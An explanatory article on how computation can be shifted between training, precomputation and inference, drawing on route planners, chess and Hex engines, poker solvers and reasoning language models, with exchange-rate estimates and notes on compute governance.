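# Trading inference compute against training compute, caching and precomputed results

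## When the work behind an answer can be done

A computer system that answers questions can work out the answers at different times. It can do most of the work before anyone asks anything, while its makers train a model or fill a table. It can work between questions, for instance by saving a result in case the same problem comes up again. Or it can wait for a question and then search or reason its way to an answer. Deliberation is the computation that goes into working out an answer or an action, whenever it happens, and a stage is a time when a system can deliberate.

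Work at one stage can partly replace work at another. How much it can replace, and at what price, matters to the engineers who pay for the computation. It also matters to governments, because some proposals for controlling artificial intelligence limit computation at only one stage.

### A route planner

Finding the fastest driving route between two places is a familiar example. *Route Planning in Transportation Networks* (Bast, Delling and colleagues, 2015) compared methods on a road map of Western Europe with 18 million junctions. The textbook method, Dijkstra's algorithm, does no work before a request arrives. It then searches outward from the starting point, always moving to the unvisited junction nearest the start, until it reaches the destination. On average, a search took 2.2 seconds and visited 9.3 million junctions.

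A newer method, contraction hierarchies, takes five minutes beforehand to add shortcuts that skip unimportant junctions. After that, answering a request takes 110 microseconds (millionths of a second) and involves checking 280 junctions. At the extreme, a lookup table stores the distance between every pair of junctions, and reading one entry takes 0.06 microseconds. But filling the table would take about 145 hours, and storing it would require more than a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of working memory, so Bast and colleagues call it impractical.

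A route planner can also do some of its work between questions, to keep up with traffic. Customizable route planning, a method built for this, splits the preparation into two parts. The slow part depends only on the layout of the roads, which seldom changes, and takes 12 minutes on a 12-core server. When traffic changes, the program recomputes only the travel times on its shortcuts, which takes about 0.37 seconds. It can then answer a driver's request in under two milliseconds.

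### When preparation pays

All these methods find the same shortest route, so they differ only in cost, and a short formula covers the comparison. If preparation costs a one-off amount F and each question afterwards costs q, then n questions cost

total cost = F + n × q.

Suppose one system prepares nothing and uses 100 units of work on each question, while another uses 10,000 units on preparation and 1 unit on each question. After 101 questions, the unprepared system has used 10,100 units and the prepared one 10,101. From the 102nd question on, the prepared system has used less work in total, and the gap grows by 99 units with each further question. In general, preparation reduces total work once the number of questions, n, exceeds the preparation work, F, divided by the work saved per question.

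On the European road map, contraction hierarchies take five minutes to prepare and save nearly 2.2 seconds per request, so they reduce the total computing time from about the 137th request. The full table takes 145 hours to prepare and saves only about 110 microseconds more per request than contraction hierarchies. It would take some 4.8 billion requests to make up those 145 hours, even ignoring the memory the table needs and assuming no road ever changed.

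The formula leaves out storage costs, the fact that stored answers go stale, and delay, which may matter more than the total bill to a person waiting for a reply. It also treats n as known, but whoever pays for the preparation often has to guess how many questions will come.

### A chess program

In chess, the quality of the answer varies along with the amount of computation. Stockfish, a free program that regularly wins computer championships, relies on heavy computation at every stage. It plays well partly because of a neural network, a mathematical function made of many simple connected units. The strengths of the connections are the network's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes training as adjusting the weights to improve performance when the model makes mistakes. Stockfish's developers trained version 19's network on hundreds of billions of positions,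 which they had scored with the network of another program, Leela.

Chess programs also prepare by storing moves and results. An early version of Stockfish distributed by Debian, a free operating system, could read opening books, which are files of recommended first moves. Endgame tables cover every position with only a few pieces left. The tables for up to seven pieces take about 17 terabytes of storage, according to the *Syzygy tablebases* page of Stockfish's documentation. During a game, Stockfish also keeps a cache of earlier results so that it doesn't have to re-examine every position it met while choosing its last move.

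During the game, a chess program searches, which means it examines many candidate moves before choosing one. It uses a tree search, listing its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own answers to those replies, and so on, like the branches of a tree. It cannot follow most lines to the end of the game, so it stops at some depth and assigns a value to the position there. Current versions of Stockfish use the trained network to calculate that value. The program then works backwards, assuming that each side picks its best move, and skips any branch that can no longer affect the choice. On the fastest hardware, Stockfish 18 can search more than 500 million positions a second.

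In a game-playing program, the network and the search do overlapping jobs. The program would never need to look more than one move ahead if its network valued every position perfectly, and it would need no network if its search could reach the end of every game. Real programs fall between these two extremes.

Elo ratings measure the strength of players and programs. The difference between two ratings gives the expected score in a match, with a draw counting as half a win. A lead of 100 points means an expected score of about 64%, and a lead of 400 points about 91%. Stockfish 19 gained up to 44 points over its predecessor, which means an expected score of up to roughly 56%. Nearly every game between good programs is a draw, and draws shrink the Elo difference. The Stockfish project gives the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws, a convincing victory that is worth only about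 60 points by the standard formula. Without the draws, the same wins and losses would be worth about 390. Testers can widen the gap by starting games from lopsided positions, so an Elo figure means little without the conditions of the test.

### A language model

A language model takes in text and produces more text. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and runs its network once for each token it writes. Running a trained model is called inference.

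Work is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the number of operations used to produce the weights, and inference compute is the number used to run the finished model. By a common approximation, training takes about 6 FLOP per weight for every token of training text, and inference takes about 2 FLOP per weight for every token of output. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of training text would then need 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP for each token it writes. F in the cost formula therefore equals the compute needed to write 30 trillion tokens.

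For years developers improved these models mainly by enlarging the training run. Reasoning models can also improve results by using more compute for each answer. Before giving its final answer, a reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, that break the problem into parts. If an ordinary model answers in 500 tokens and a reasoning model of the same size writes 50,000, the reasoning model uses about a hundred times as much inference compute. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from this extra inference compute and from refinements after the main training run. Training a model to reason well also takes more compute, so developers have been adding compute at both stages.

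### Equal performance

When quality varies, one can compare training and inference at a fixed level of quality. On a chart with training compute along the bottom and inference compute up the side, where each step on either axis is a factor of ten, an equal-performance curve joins all the combinations that reach the same score. The curve slopes downward because a model with less training needs more inference to reach that score.

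The exchange rate is the factor by which inference compute must grow to make up for a tenfold cut in training compute. Suppose one model takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train and 10¹⁴ FLOP per answer, and another reaches the same score with 10²⁴ FLOP of training and 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per answer. The exchange rate is 30. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on n, the number of answers. The second model saves 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in training and uses less compute in total until it has given about 3.1 billion answers. A company with hundreds of millions of customers would therefore choose the first model, while a laboratory with a few thousand hard problems would choose the second. Measured rates often lie between 10 and 100, according to Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, which draws on a 2021 study by Jones and a 2023 survey by Villalobos and Atkinson.

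No single exchange rate between training and inference compute holds across the whole chart. Each stage has a plateau, a level past which more compute brings no further gain while compute at the other stage stays fixed. These plateaus bend the curve into an L. Towards the left, where training compute is low, the curve turns straight up because no amount of inference can make up for too little training. It flattens towards the right because even a very well-trained model must do some work to answer. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) found rough L-shapes when sorting the benchmark scores of many models by training compute and tokens used. Tokens are an imperfect measure of inference compute because a large model uses more compute on each one, so the same curves drawn in FLOP would look somewhat different.

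### Substitutes, complements and efficiency gains

People who say that inference "can replace" training, or that a new model "needs less compute", may have any of several relationships in mind.

Substitution means doing more work in either training or inference to reduce the work in the other, while keeping performance the same. Tree search and chains of thought reduce the training needed but use more compute at inference. Developers can also do the reverse by training a smaller model on more text than would minimize training compute for the same performance. The smaller model then needs less compute per answer because, according to Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, the compute needed to process a token is proportional to the size of the model, at least for short texts.

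Complementarity means that more work at one stage makes work at the other more productive. If a model solves a certain problem once in a thousand independent attempts, and correct solutions can be recognised reliably, making ten attempts instead of one raises its chance of success from 0.1% to 1%. If training raises the model's success rate to one in twenty, the same ten attempts raise its chance from 5% to 40%. The effect fades at high success rates, because a model that already succeeds nine times in ten has little left to gain. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) likewise finds that extra inference helps most at middling skill. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) derives a related result in a simplified mathematical model of learning, in which training raises the rate at which extra attempts improve results until that rate levels off. Up to that point, the best plan puts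 more of the budget into training than it would if the rate were fixed.

Training compute and inference compute can be both substitutes and complements. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has proposed a formula in which the output of a stock of AI systems is proportional to I × Tᶜ, where I is inference compute, T is training compute and c is a constant, perhaps near 1. If c is 1, a tenfold increase in I makes up for a tenfold cut in T, so the two are substitutes. They are also complements, because each extra unit of I adds more output when T is larger, and doubling both quadruples the output. The formula assumes that twice as many running copies do twice as much work, which fits many separate tasks better than a single hard question. Epoch AI expects the trade-off to hold over only a few orders of magnitude.

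An efficiency gain, such as one from a better algorithm, shifts the whole curve towards the corner of the chart, so that the same score takes less training, less inference or less of both, with no increase in either. Such a gain is easy to mistake for substitution if you look only at training or only at inference. Someone who moves from version 14 of Stockfish to version 17 can analyse games at least six times faster at roughly the same quality. All of that speedup is an efficiency gain if the newer network took no more compute to train, but any part that came from a longer training run is substitution. Epoch AI reported on its *AI scaling* page in November 2026 that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The difference, a factor of about 1.8, suggests that each unit of compute did more work, but it doesn't show how much extra training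 that took, so part of the gain could be substitution.

Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that a shift towards inference compute could profoundly affect AI governance. Rules that cap training compute don't limit the compute used at inference, so they may restrict what a system can do, or they may mainly move its deliberation from training to inference.

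## Training against search in board games

Board games are the easiest place to measure how much inference compute can replace training compute. A match between two programs gives an exact score, and a small game takes so little compute that one researcher can train hundreds of programs on it. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured this trade-off in Hex, and later authors still quote its exchange rate between training and inference compute.

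### How the programs learn and search

Early game programs put most of their compute into search. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, evaluated more than 100 million positions a second and used hand-written rules to decide which lines to skip, according to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025). Jones used AlphaZero, a newer method that learns a game without examples of human play. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win.

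Search then tests these first impressions by growing a tree of positions, called nodes, one at a time. On each pass the program starts from the current position and works down the tree, always taking the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n).

Here Q is the average result that search has found for the move so far, and P is the probability the network gave it. N is the number of times search has passed through the position, n is the number of times it has tried this move, and c is a constant. A move scores well if its results so far are good, or if the network gave it a high probability and search has rarely tried it. When the program reaches a new position, it runs the network once and uses the estimate to update every move on the path. The compute needed for a search is therefore roughly the number of nodes times the compute needed to run the network once.

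Training uses the same search. The program plays against itself and records which moves search preferred and who won. It then adjusts the network's weights so that the network's predictions without search come closer to both. The improved network guides the next round of searches, and the cycle repeats. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) left weight adjustment out of their training compute totals because their programs ran the network about 2,000 times in self-play for every pass that adjusted it. Nearly all the training compute in such a program goes to search done before the real game starts, and the weights store the results.

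### The Hex experiment

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped grid of hexagons. The first to connect their two opposite sides wins, and draws are impossible. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved about 2,800 snapshots at different points in training. Jones then had the snapshots play one another and used the results to calculate Elo ratings relative to perfect play, which computers can achieve on boards this small.

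With very little training, the agents played no better than chance. Past a certain point, their ratings rose by about 500 Elo for each tenfold increase in training compute, until they levelled off at perfect play. A 500-point lead means an expected score of about 95%. Larger boards needed more compute before ratings began to rise, but the gain per tenfold increase was about the same on every board size.

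All the models searched 64 nodes per move during training. Jones then varied the search at test time from 1 node, where the agent plays from the network's initial output without looking ahead, to 512. On the 9×9 board, ten times more training could replace about fifteen times more search, down to the minimum of one node.

The trade-off is a straight line on a log-log plot, so the effects of successive cuts multiply. Each tenfold cut in training compute requires about 15 times more search, so two require about 15 × 15 = 225 times more. Halving training compute requires about 2.3 times more search. Epoch AI's formula, I × Tᶜ, would describe this trade-off with c at about 1.18, close to its suggested value of 1.

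Three tenfold cuts in training compute would require 3,375 times as much search. Jones's largest search was 512 times the smallest, so the measurements don't show whether the pattern holds beyond a little over two tenfold cuts.

### Why search can replace so much training

According to Jones, search can replace some training because it can use all its compute to find a good move in the current position. Training has to improve the agent's play across all the positions it might meet, most of which will never come up in any particular game.

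Jones also offers a toy model of why players with more compute tend to win. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the player with the highest number wins. If one player draws 200 numbers and the other 100, each of the 300 is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins two-thirds of the time. Hex agents with twice their opponent's training compute also won roughly two-thirds of their games. They performed as if more compute gave an agent a larger pool of strategies, and the agent with the best strategy won.

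Neither idea predicts a rate of 15. The first explains why searching one position takes little compute compared with training, but it is equally consistent with a rate of 5 or 50. The toy model has only one kind of compute, so it cannot give a rate between two kinds.

### What the trade costs in operations

Cutting training compute by a factor of 10 means searching 15 times as many nodes, but the two factors apply to very different amounts. Suppose one agent takes 10¹⁵ FLOP to train and searches 32 nodes per move, while another takes 10¹⁴ FLOP and searches 480. The training figures are only illustrative. The second agent takes 9 × 10¹⁴ fewer FLOP to train but examines 448 more nodes on every move.

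How long the saving in training compute lasts depends on how much compute each node takes, and the published figures for this conflict. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, fitted curves to Jones's results and gave about 4.12 million FLOP per node for a network with two layers of 128 units. At that rate, the extra search takes about 1.8 billion FLOP per move and uses up the saving after about half a million moves.

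However, the figure from Caballero and colleagues looks too high, probably because it covers a whole 64-node search. Jones puts one run of a larger network, with two layers of 512 units, at 500,000 FLOP. By a similar count, the smaller network needs roughly 64,000 FLOP per run, or about 4.1 million for 64 runs. At 64,000 FLOP per node, the extra search takes about 29 million FLOP per move and uses up the saving after about 31 million moves. With the larger network, the saving is used up after about 4 million moves.

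Even the lowest of these estimates, half a million moves, would be enough for at least 12,000 games of Hex on a 9×9 board, since neither player can make more than 41 moves in a game.

Each further tenfold cut in training compute saves a tenth as much as the previous cut and adds fifteen times as many nodes per move, so the number of moves it takes for the extra search to use up the saving falls by a factor of 150. If the first cut reduces total compute for anyone planning fewer than 300 million moves, the second does so only for someone planning fewer than 2 million.

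### Connect Four, Pentago and chess

Neumann and Gros also tested how ratings grow with training compute in Connect Four and Pentago. In Connect Four, players drop pieces into a vertical grid and try to line up four. In Pentago, they try to line up five and rotate a quarter of the board after every move. Ratings again rose by a constant amount with each tenfold increase in training compute until play was nearly perfect, but the gain was less than half as large as in Hex.

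| Game | Elo gained per tenfold training compute | Expected score with twice the opponent's training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Toy model | 400 | 67% |
| Hex | about 500 | 70% |
| Connect Four | about 220 | 59% |
| Pentago | about 220 | 59% |

Neumann and Gros could not explain the difference. They suggest it may come from the games or from the networks, since Jones made networks both deeper and wider while they only made theirs wider. The close match between Hex and the toy model doesn't extend to these two games.

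They also varied the search at test time, but only for fully trained Connect Four agents. Every agent had the same inference compute budget per move, so the smallest networks could search up to a hundred times more nodes than the largest. Larger networks still played better, up to a size that depended on the budget. The experiment compares network size with the amount of search, so it doesn't give an exchange rate between search and training compute.

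In one chess program, more search kept improving play, but each tenfold increase helped less than the one before. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained an AlphaZero-style program for two and a half days on a single computer with eight graphics processors, which cost about $43 to rent. Braun then varied the program's amount of search in games against fixed-strength versions of Stockfish. Its rating was 1,658 without search and 2,456 with 100 searches (passes down the tree) per move. Going from 100 to 1,000 searches added 469 points, the next tenfold increase added 189, and the one after that added 137.

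In Hex, Jones's figures imply a gain of about 425 Elo for each tenfold increase in search, where the exchange rate of 15 holds. Braun's program gained about that much between 100 and 1,000 searches and far less beyond that. As the gains shrink, making up for the same loss of strength takes more additional search. An exchange rate measured with small searches would therefore overstate the benefit of adding search to large ones.

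Braun also trained a network with 13.4 times fewer weights to imitate the full one. With 100,000 searches per move, the small network reached 2,873, slightly below the 2,925 that the full network reached with 1,000. The margins of error overlap, but the small network showed no advantage over the full one despite searching a hundred times more.

An earlier small network did match its larger teacher's playing strength when both used about the same amount of arithmetic per move, with 850 searches for the small network and 64 for the teacher. But in the time the teacher needed for its 64 searches, the small network could complete only 186, which left it 166 Elo behind. FLOP counts can therefore understate how long search with a small network takes.

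None of these experiments repeats Jones's measurement of the trade-off between training and search. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) still gives the figures of 10 and 15, although the 15 comes from one study of one game. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) also relies on AlphaZero results when it describes a clear trade-off between the two.

### Poker

Search is harder in poker because the players can't see each other's cards. Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, illustrate this with a small game. Player 1 sees the result of a coin toss and can either sell the coin or play. If Player 1 sells, they gain 50 cents if the coin landed heads and lose 50 cents if it landed tails. If Player 1 plays, Player 2 guesses how the coin landed and wins a dollar if right or loses a dollar if wrong.

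Player 2 should guess tails three-quarters of the time. If the two selling prices are swapped, Player 2 should guess heads three-quarters of the time, even though the guessing part of the game is unchanged. The best guessing strategy depends on what Player 1 could have earned by selling, so a program that examines only the guessing part cannot find it. In chess or Hex, by contrast, a program can work out the best move from the current position alone.

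Poker programs start with a plan for the whole game. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, so the programs solve a simplified version that sorts similar situations into groups called buckets. Brown and Sandholm call the result a blueprint. Their method takes the part of the game that the players have reached and solves it again in finer detail, using the blueprint to estimate what the opponent could have earned in other parts of the game. This method was a key component of Libratus, the first program to beat top humans at this form of poker.

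The researchers tested the method on smaller poker games, where they could calculate how much each strategy would lose to a perfect opponent. Losses are measured in thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory bet) per hand. In one game, a blueprint with 200 buckets lost 284 without search and 49 with it, while one with 30,000 buckets lost 41 without search. Search therefore made up for nearly all of a 150-fold difference in detail. In another game, where players see one more shared card, a 200-bucket blueprint with search lost 113, while a 20,000-bucket blueprint without search lost 346.

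These results show that search can help a great deal in poker, but they don't give an exchange rate like the one for Hex, because the number of buckets is only a rough proxy for the compute used to make the blueprint. The lowest loss in the first game, about 9 units, came from combining search with the most detailed blueprint, so the two were complements as well as substitutes.

Search can also make a poker program worse. The simplest method assumes that the opponent has followed the blueprint up to the current point, so an opponent can exploit it by playing differently. The method worked well in most of the tests, but when Brown and Sandholm applied it to the 30,000-bucket blueprint, the loss rose from 41 units to 397.

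Noam Brown, now at OpenAI, still uses this work as evidence for the value of inference compute. In his Stanford lecture *RL for LLMs*, Brown (2026) presents the 2017 poker results next to those of the Go program AlphaGo Zero, then asks whether language models have an equally general way to use more inference compute.

### What these games have in common

Board games suit search unusually well. Their rules are exact, so a program can list every legal move and compute exactly what position would follow from any line of play. The rules also determine the result of every finished game without human judgment, and both training and search depend on that result.

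Unclear game results harmed training in one of Braun's earlier chess runs. To keep noisy positions from very long games from dominating the training data, Braun had the program leave the final stages of those games out of training and search less in them. The program then became bad at finishing won positions, so more games reached the maximum length without a winner, and it had to label those games with its own estimates. At worst, more than a third of the new training positions had these labels, which were unreliable and made the next games even harder to finish.

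Hidden information makes a simulator less useful, because the program doesn't know which position it is in. In two-player Texas hold'em, a player's two hidden cards have only 1,326 possible combinations, few enough for a program to consider them all. Stratego, a board game with 40 hidden pieces on each side, has an enormous number of possible arrangements. In a 2025 Latent Space interview, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, Brown said that the existing poker methods stop working there.

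Brown also pointed out that in games where one player's gain is the other's loss, self-play leads towards a strategy that doesn't lose on average, whoever the opponent is. With more players, or with goals that partly overlap, that guarantee disappears and such a defensive strategy may not even be useful. In an earlier interview, Imbue's *Noam Brown, FAIR* (2023), Brown described the ways of using inference compute in poker and Go as "relatively domain specific" and said that a truly general method could bring huge gains.

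## Training against reasoning time in language models

OpenAI announced a more general method in September 2024 with o1, its first reasoning model. It trained o1 by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes the kinds of reasoning that succeed more likely. The announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), included two charts of o1's accuracy on AIME, a difficult American high-school mathematics exam. Accuracy rose steadily with training compute in one chart and with the compute used on each problem in the other. Both charts have a logarithmic compute axis, so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the compute by the same factor.

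The charts don't show how much reasoning would make up for less training overall. Their training axis probably leaves out pretraining, the stage before reinforcement learning in which a language model learns to predict the next token in a vast amount of text. Epoch AI argues in *How far can reasoning models scale* that including it would have required OpenAI to train many versions of o1 with highly incomplete pretraining.

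### A small model against one 14 times larger

A month before o1, *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared pretraining and inference compute directly. The study tested a model from Google's PaLM 2 family and a second model with about 14 times as many weights on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. The larger model gave one answer to each problem. The smaller one could use extra compute either to revise its answer repeatedly or to write many candidate solutions while a verifier, another trained model, scored each step and steered the search.

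For a fair comparison, both models had to use the same total compute. Let X be the small model's training compute and Y the inference compute it would use over its lifetime if it gave one answer per question. The researchers assume that both models train on the same amount of text, so a model with M times the weights uses M times as much compute for training and for inference, or M(X + Y) in total. The small model can put everything it saves into longer inference. Its inference compute can then grow by a factor k, where X + kY = M(X + Y), which gives

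k = M + (M − 1) × X / Y.

The budget k depends heavily on how much the models will be used. Snell and colleagues tried three levels of use, expressed as the number of tokens the model writes for each token of its training text. With M at 14, the formula gives these budgets:

| Tokens written per training token | Small model's inference budget, relative to one answer of its own | The same budget, relative to one answer from the larger model |
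|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 times | 18 times |
| 0.79 | 63 times | 4.5 times |
| 22 | 16 times | 1.1 times |

The small model generally beat the larger one on easy and medium questions when use was light, but only on easy questions when use was heavy. On the hardest questions, extra inference compute helped very little at any budget, and a larger model was a better use of compute.

Where the small model won under light use, at most 18 times more inference compute made up for 14 times less training compute. This gives an exchange rate of at most about 13 times more inference compute for each tenfold cut in training compute, slightly below the 15 that Jones found in Hex. On easy questions the rate was close to 1, because the small model won even with barely more inference compute per question than the large one. On the hardest questions, no amount of extra inference compute may be enough to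 make up for less training.

The researchers defined difficulty relative to the small model, running it 2,048 times on every question and sorting the questions into five groups by how often it succeeded. This sorting used the correct answers, which nobody has in practice, and the comparison leaves out the compute it required. They then chose the best method for each group. Revising worked best on easy questions, while hard ones needed a mixture of revisions and fresh attempts. Choosing the method by difficulty matched the usual approach of picking the best of many independent answers, with as little as a quarter of the compute.

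Snell and colleagues had to train their model specially to revise and verify, because ordinary models did both badly. Reasoning models now learn to notice and correct mistakes within a single chain of thought. MATH has also become too easy to separate the best models, and o1 already solved 94.8% of it on the first try. By September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a far more advanced set of problems.

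### Separating better training from longer reasoning

A reasoning model has had more training than its predecessor and also writes much more before it answers. *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (Ord, October 2025) proposed a way to separate the effects of these two changes. The method plots scores against the number of tokens per answer, on a logarithmic scale. Running a reasoning model with different amounts of reasoning gives a series of points, which lie roughly on a rising straight line on the benchmarks Ord examined. The base model, from which the reasoning model was made, is a single point below that line. The vertical gap between that point and the line is the gain from the extra training at the same answer length. The rest of the rise, along the line, came from longer reasoning.

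| Benchmark | Points gained at equal length | Further points gained from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The reasoning behind these gains was up to 30 times longer on MATH and more than 10 times longer on GPQA Diamond.

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had earlier credited about half the gain to training and half to reasoning time. They measured the effect of training by switching off the reasoning model's thinking, but the model still wrote about twice as much as the base model, which they acknowledged made their split uncertain. Ord removes that difference by comparing the models at equal output length.

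Ord's figures come from one pair of Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, which Ord assumes was the base for 3.7. If Anthropic had improved the base model in between, some of the gain at equal reasoning length would have come from those improvements, and reinforcement learning would have contributed even less. The straight-line fit is a weaker point, because scores can't exceed 100%. On the mock AIME, Ord also tried curves that level off near the top, and longer reasoning still accounted for most of the gain.

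The 28-point gain on MATH needed both longer reasoning and better training. The base model could not have achieved it just by writing 30 times as much, because reinforcement learning taught its successor to use such long chains. Ord's split is therefore most useful as a guide to costs. A developer pays once for the points gained at equal length, but pays for the points gained from longer reasoning again with every answer.

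Calculating an exchange rate also requires knowing how much extra training would have produced the same gain. Ruiloba Portilla cites an estimate that reasoning models did as well on the same three benchmarks as ordinary models of similar scale trained with ten times the compute. Together with chains 10 to 30 times longer, this suggests a rate between 10 and 30. The estimate is rough because part of the gain came at equal reasoning length.

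### An exchange rate from public test results

Ruiloba Portilla's own measurements cover many more models, combining test results from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. Ruiloba Portilla sorted the models into bands by training compute, each half an order of magnitude wide, and divided their test runs into eight groups by the number of tokens written. Averaging the ten best scores in each group gave one curve per band, showing how scores rise with tokens.

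On GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP reached a score of 70% with 111,300 tokens, while models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of 25. However, the token counts differ by a factor of only about 14, or 1.16 orders of magnitude, which is very close to Jones's 15. On a test of reasoning over long documents, the factor was about 10.

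Ruiloba Portilla compares the result with the survey by Villalobos and Atkinson, who put the rate between 10 and 100. Both 14 and 25 fall within that range, but it is so wide that many other results would too. The survey also wasn't specifically about reasoning models.

The agreement with Hex may be partly luck. Models in two bands nominally a factor of ten apart can differ in training compute by a factor of anywhere from 3 to 32. With the same token counts, a factor of 3 would imply a rate of about 200, and a factor of 32 a rate of about 6. Most of the training figures for closed models are estimates. Newer models also score higher with the same number of tokens, so if the models in the higher band were newer on average, some of their advantage would come from improved efficiency.

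Converting tokens to FLOP lowers the rate, because a smaller model uses less compute on each token. If a developer uses ten times more training compute and divides the increase evenly between model size and the amount of training text, the larger model has about 3.2 times as many weights. The smaller model then generates 14 times as many tokens but uses only about 4.5 times as much inference compute. The correction is much smaller for OpenAI's open-weight models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger one took about nine times more compute to train, but it uses only 5.1 billion of its 117 billion weights on each token, compared with 3.6 billion for the smaller one. For a pair like this, 14 times the tokens would mean about 10 times the FLOP.

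Ruiloba Portilla also grouped models into half-year release periods to look for changes over time. In every period, gains shrank as the number of tokens grew, and in most periods the run with the most tokens didn't have the best score. Later models score higher with the same number of tokens, and on most of the benchmarks they keep improving up to a larger number. It is less clear whether each additional token now adds more to the score. According to the study's summary, the slopes show no consistent trend, but according to its closing discussion they steepened on some benchmarks, and according to its appendix on most. The measurements as described fit the summary best, since the slope fell steadily on AIME and went up and down on the other benchmarks.

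The two gpt-oss models allow a cleaner comparison, because OpenAI released them on the same day. Both have a setting for how long they reason. The larger model scored higher on every benchmark at every reasoning length, but the benefit of more reasoning varied widely. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests conversations that involve tool use, the smaller model gained more. Each estimate of these gains uses only two points, low effort and high effort.

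Ruiloba Portilla finds that on harder benchmarks, the larger model tends to gain more from longer reasoning than the smaller one, and suggests that task length may matter too. This is evidence that inference replaces training less effectively on hard tasks, although the study concludes that it does so most effectively on hard, long ones. A small model that gains little from longer reasoning on a hard task needs a very large increase in reasoning to catch up, and it may reach its plateau first.

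In *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models*, Prucs, Csutora and colleagues (2025) estimated the FLOP that 19 open models used per question, rather than counting tokens. Some models with 1 to 8 billion weights matched others with more than 30 billion by reasoning for longer, and still used less inference compute overall. They conclude that reasoning can replace model size. But they didn't count training compute, and a small model that gets the same score with less inference compute must have some other advantage, such as better training or a better design. Scores on the easier benchmarks levelled off below 10¹⁶ FLOP per question, while those on AIME and GPQA Diamond kept rising for longer. Nearly all the models used more compute on the questions they got wrong than on those they got right, so a long chain of thought is often a sign that the answer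 is wrong.

### Effort settings in 2026

Developers now let customers choose an effort setting, which changes how much a model reasons without changing its weights. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent models at up to five settings each. They used two benchmarks that a model answers in a single response, AIME and GPQA Diamond, and two that it works through in many steps as an agent, Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) and SWE-Bench Pro (repairs to real software).

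Their results for two of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, the cheap luna and the expensive sol, come closest to an equal-performance comparison:

| Benchmark | luna, low effort | luna, extra-high effort | sol, low effort | sol, extra-high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 75.7% | 96.7% | 96.7% | 99.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | 81.8% | 90.0% | 91.0% | 93.1% |
| Terminal-Bench | 49.4% | 70.8% | 76.4% | 82.0% |
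| SWE-Bench Pro, corrected | 47.7% | 56.8% | 59.1% | 59.1% |

On AIME, luna at extra-high effort got the same score as sol at low effort. It scored slightly lower on the other three benchmarks, though the margins of error on the two agent benchmarks are wide. All of luna's AIME runs together cost $4.90, compared with $72.40 for sol's, so the cheaper model can be good value. These results don't give an exchange rate between training and inference compute, because OpenAI has not published either model's training compute and prices are only a loose guide to FLOP.

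Gains from more reasoning effort shrink towards the top of the effort scale. *Finding the Performance–Cost–Speed Sweet Spot With LLMs*, a blog post based on Artificial Analysis data, lists sol's scores on that company's Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. Going from low to medium effort raised the score from 51 to 56 and the cost per task from 18 to 29 cents. The last step, from extra-high to maximum, added 2 points and 32 cents per task.

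Switching reasoning off can make an agent more expensive to run. An agent can reason before it acts or proceed by trial and error, and both use inference compute. On agent tasks that luna solved at every reasoning setting, it averaged 21.5 model calls with no reasoning and 5.4 at low effort. Each call processes the task's full history, so running without reasoning cost 4.6 times as much as running at low effort.

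Newer models often need fewer tokens for the same result. In September tests by Artificial Analysis (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the Intelligence Index, using 27,000 output tokens per task compared with Fable's 78,000. In November, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* again promised better results on demanding tasks with fewer tokens. Without knowing the training compute, outsiders can't tell whether these savings come from substituting training compute for inference compute or from greater efficiency.

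Token counts can also make a new model look cheaper than it is. As a coding agent, GPT-6 Astra used a third as many tokens per task as GPT-5.6 sol, yet each task cost about 15% more, because OpenAI charges 2.5 times as much per token. If the higher price reflects a larger model, compute per task fell much less than the number of tokens did.

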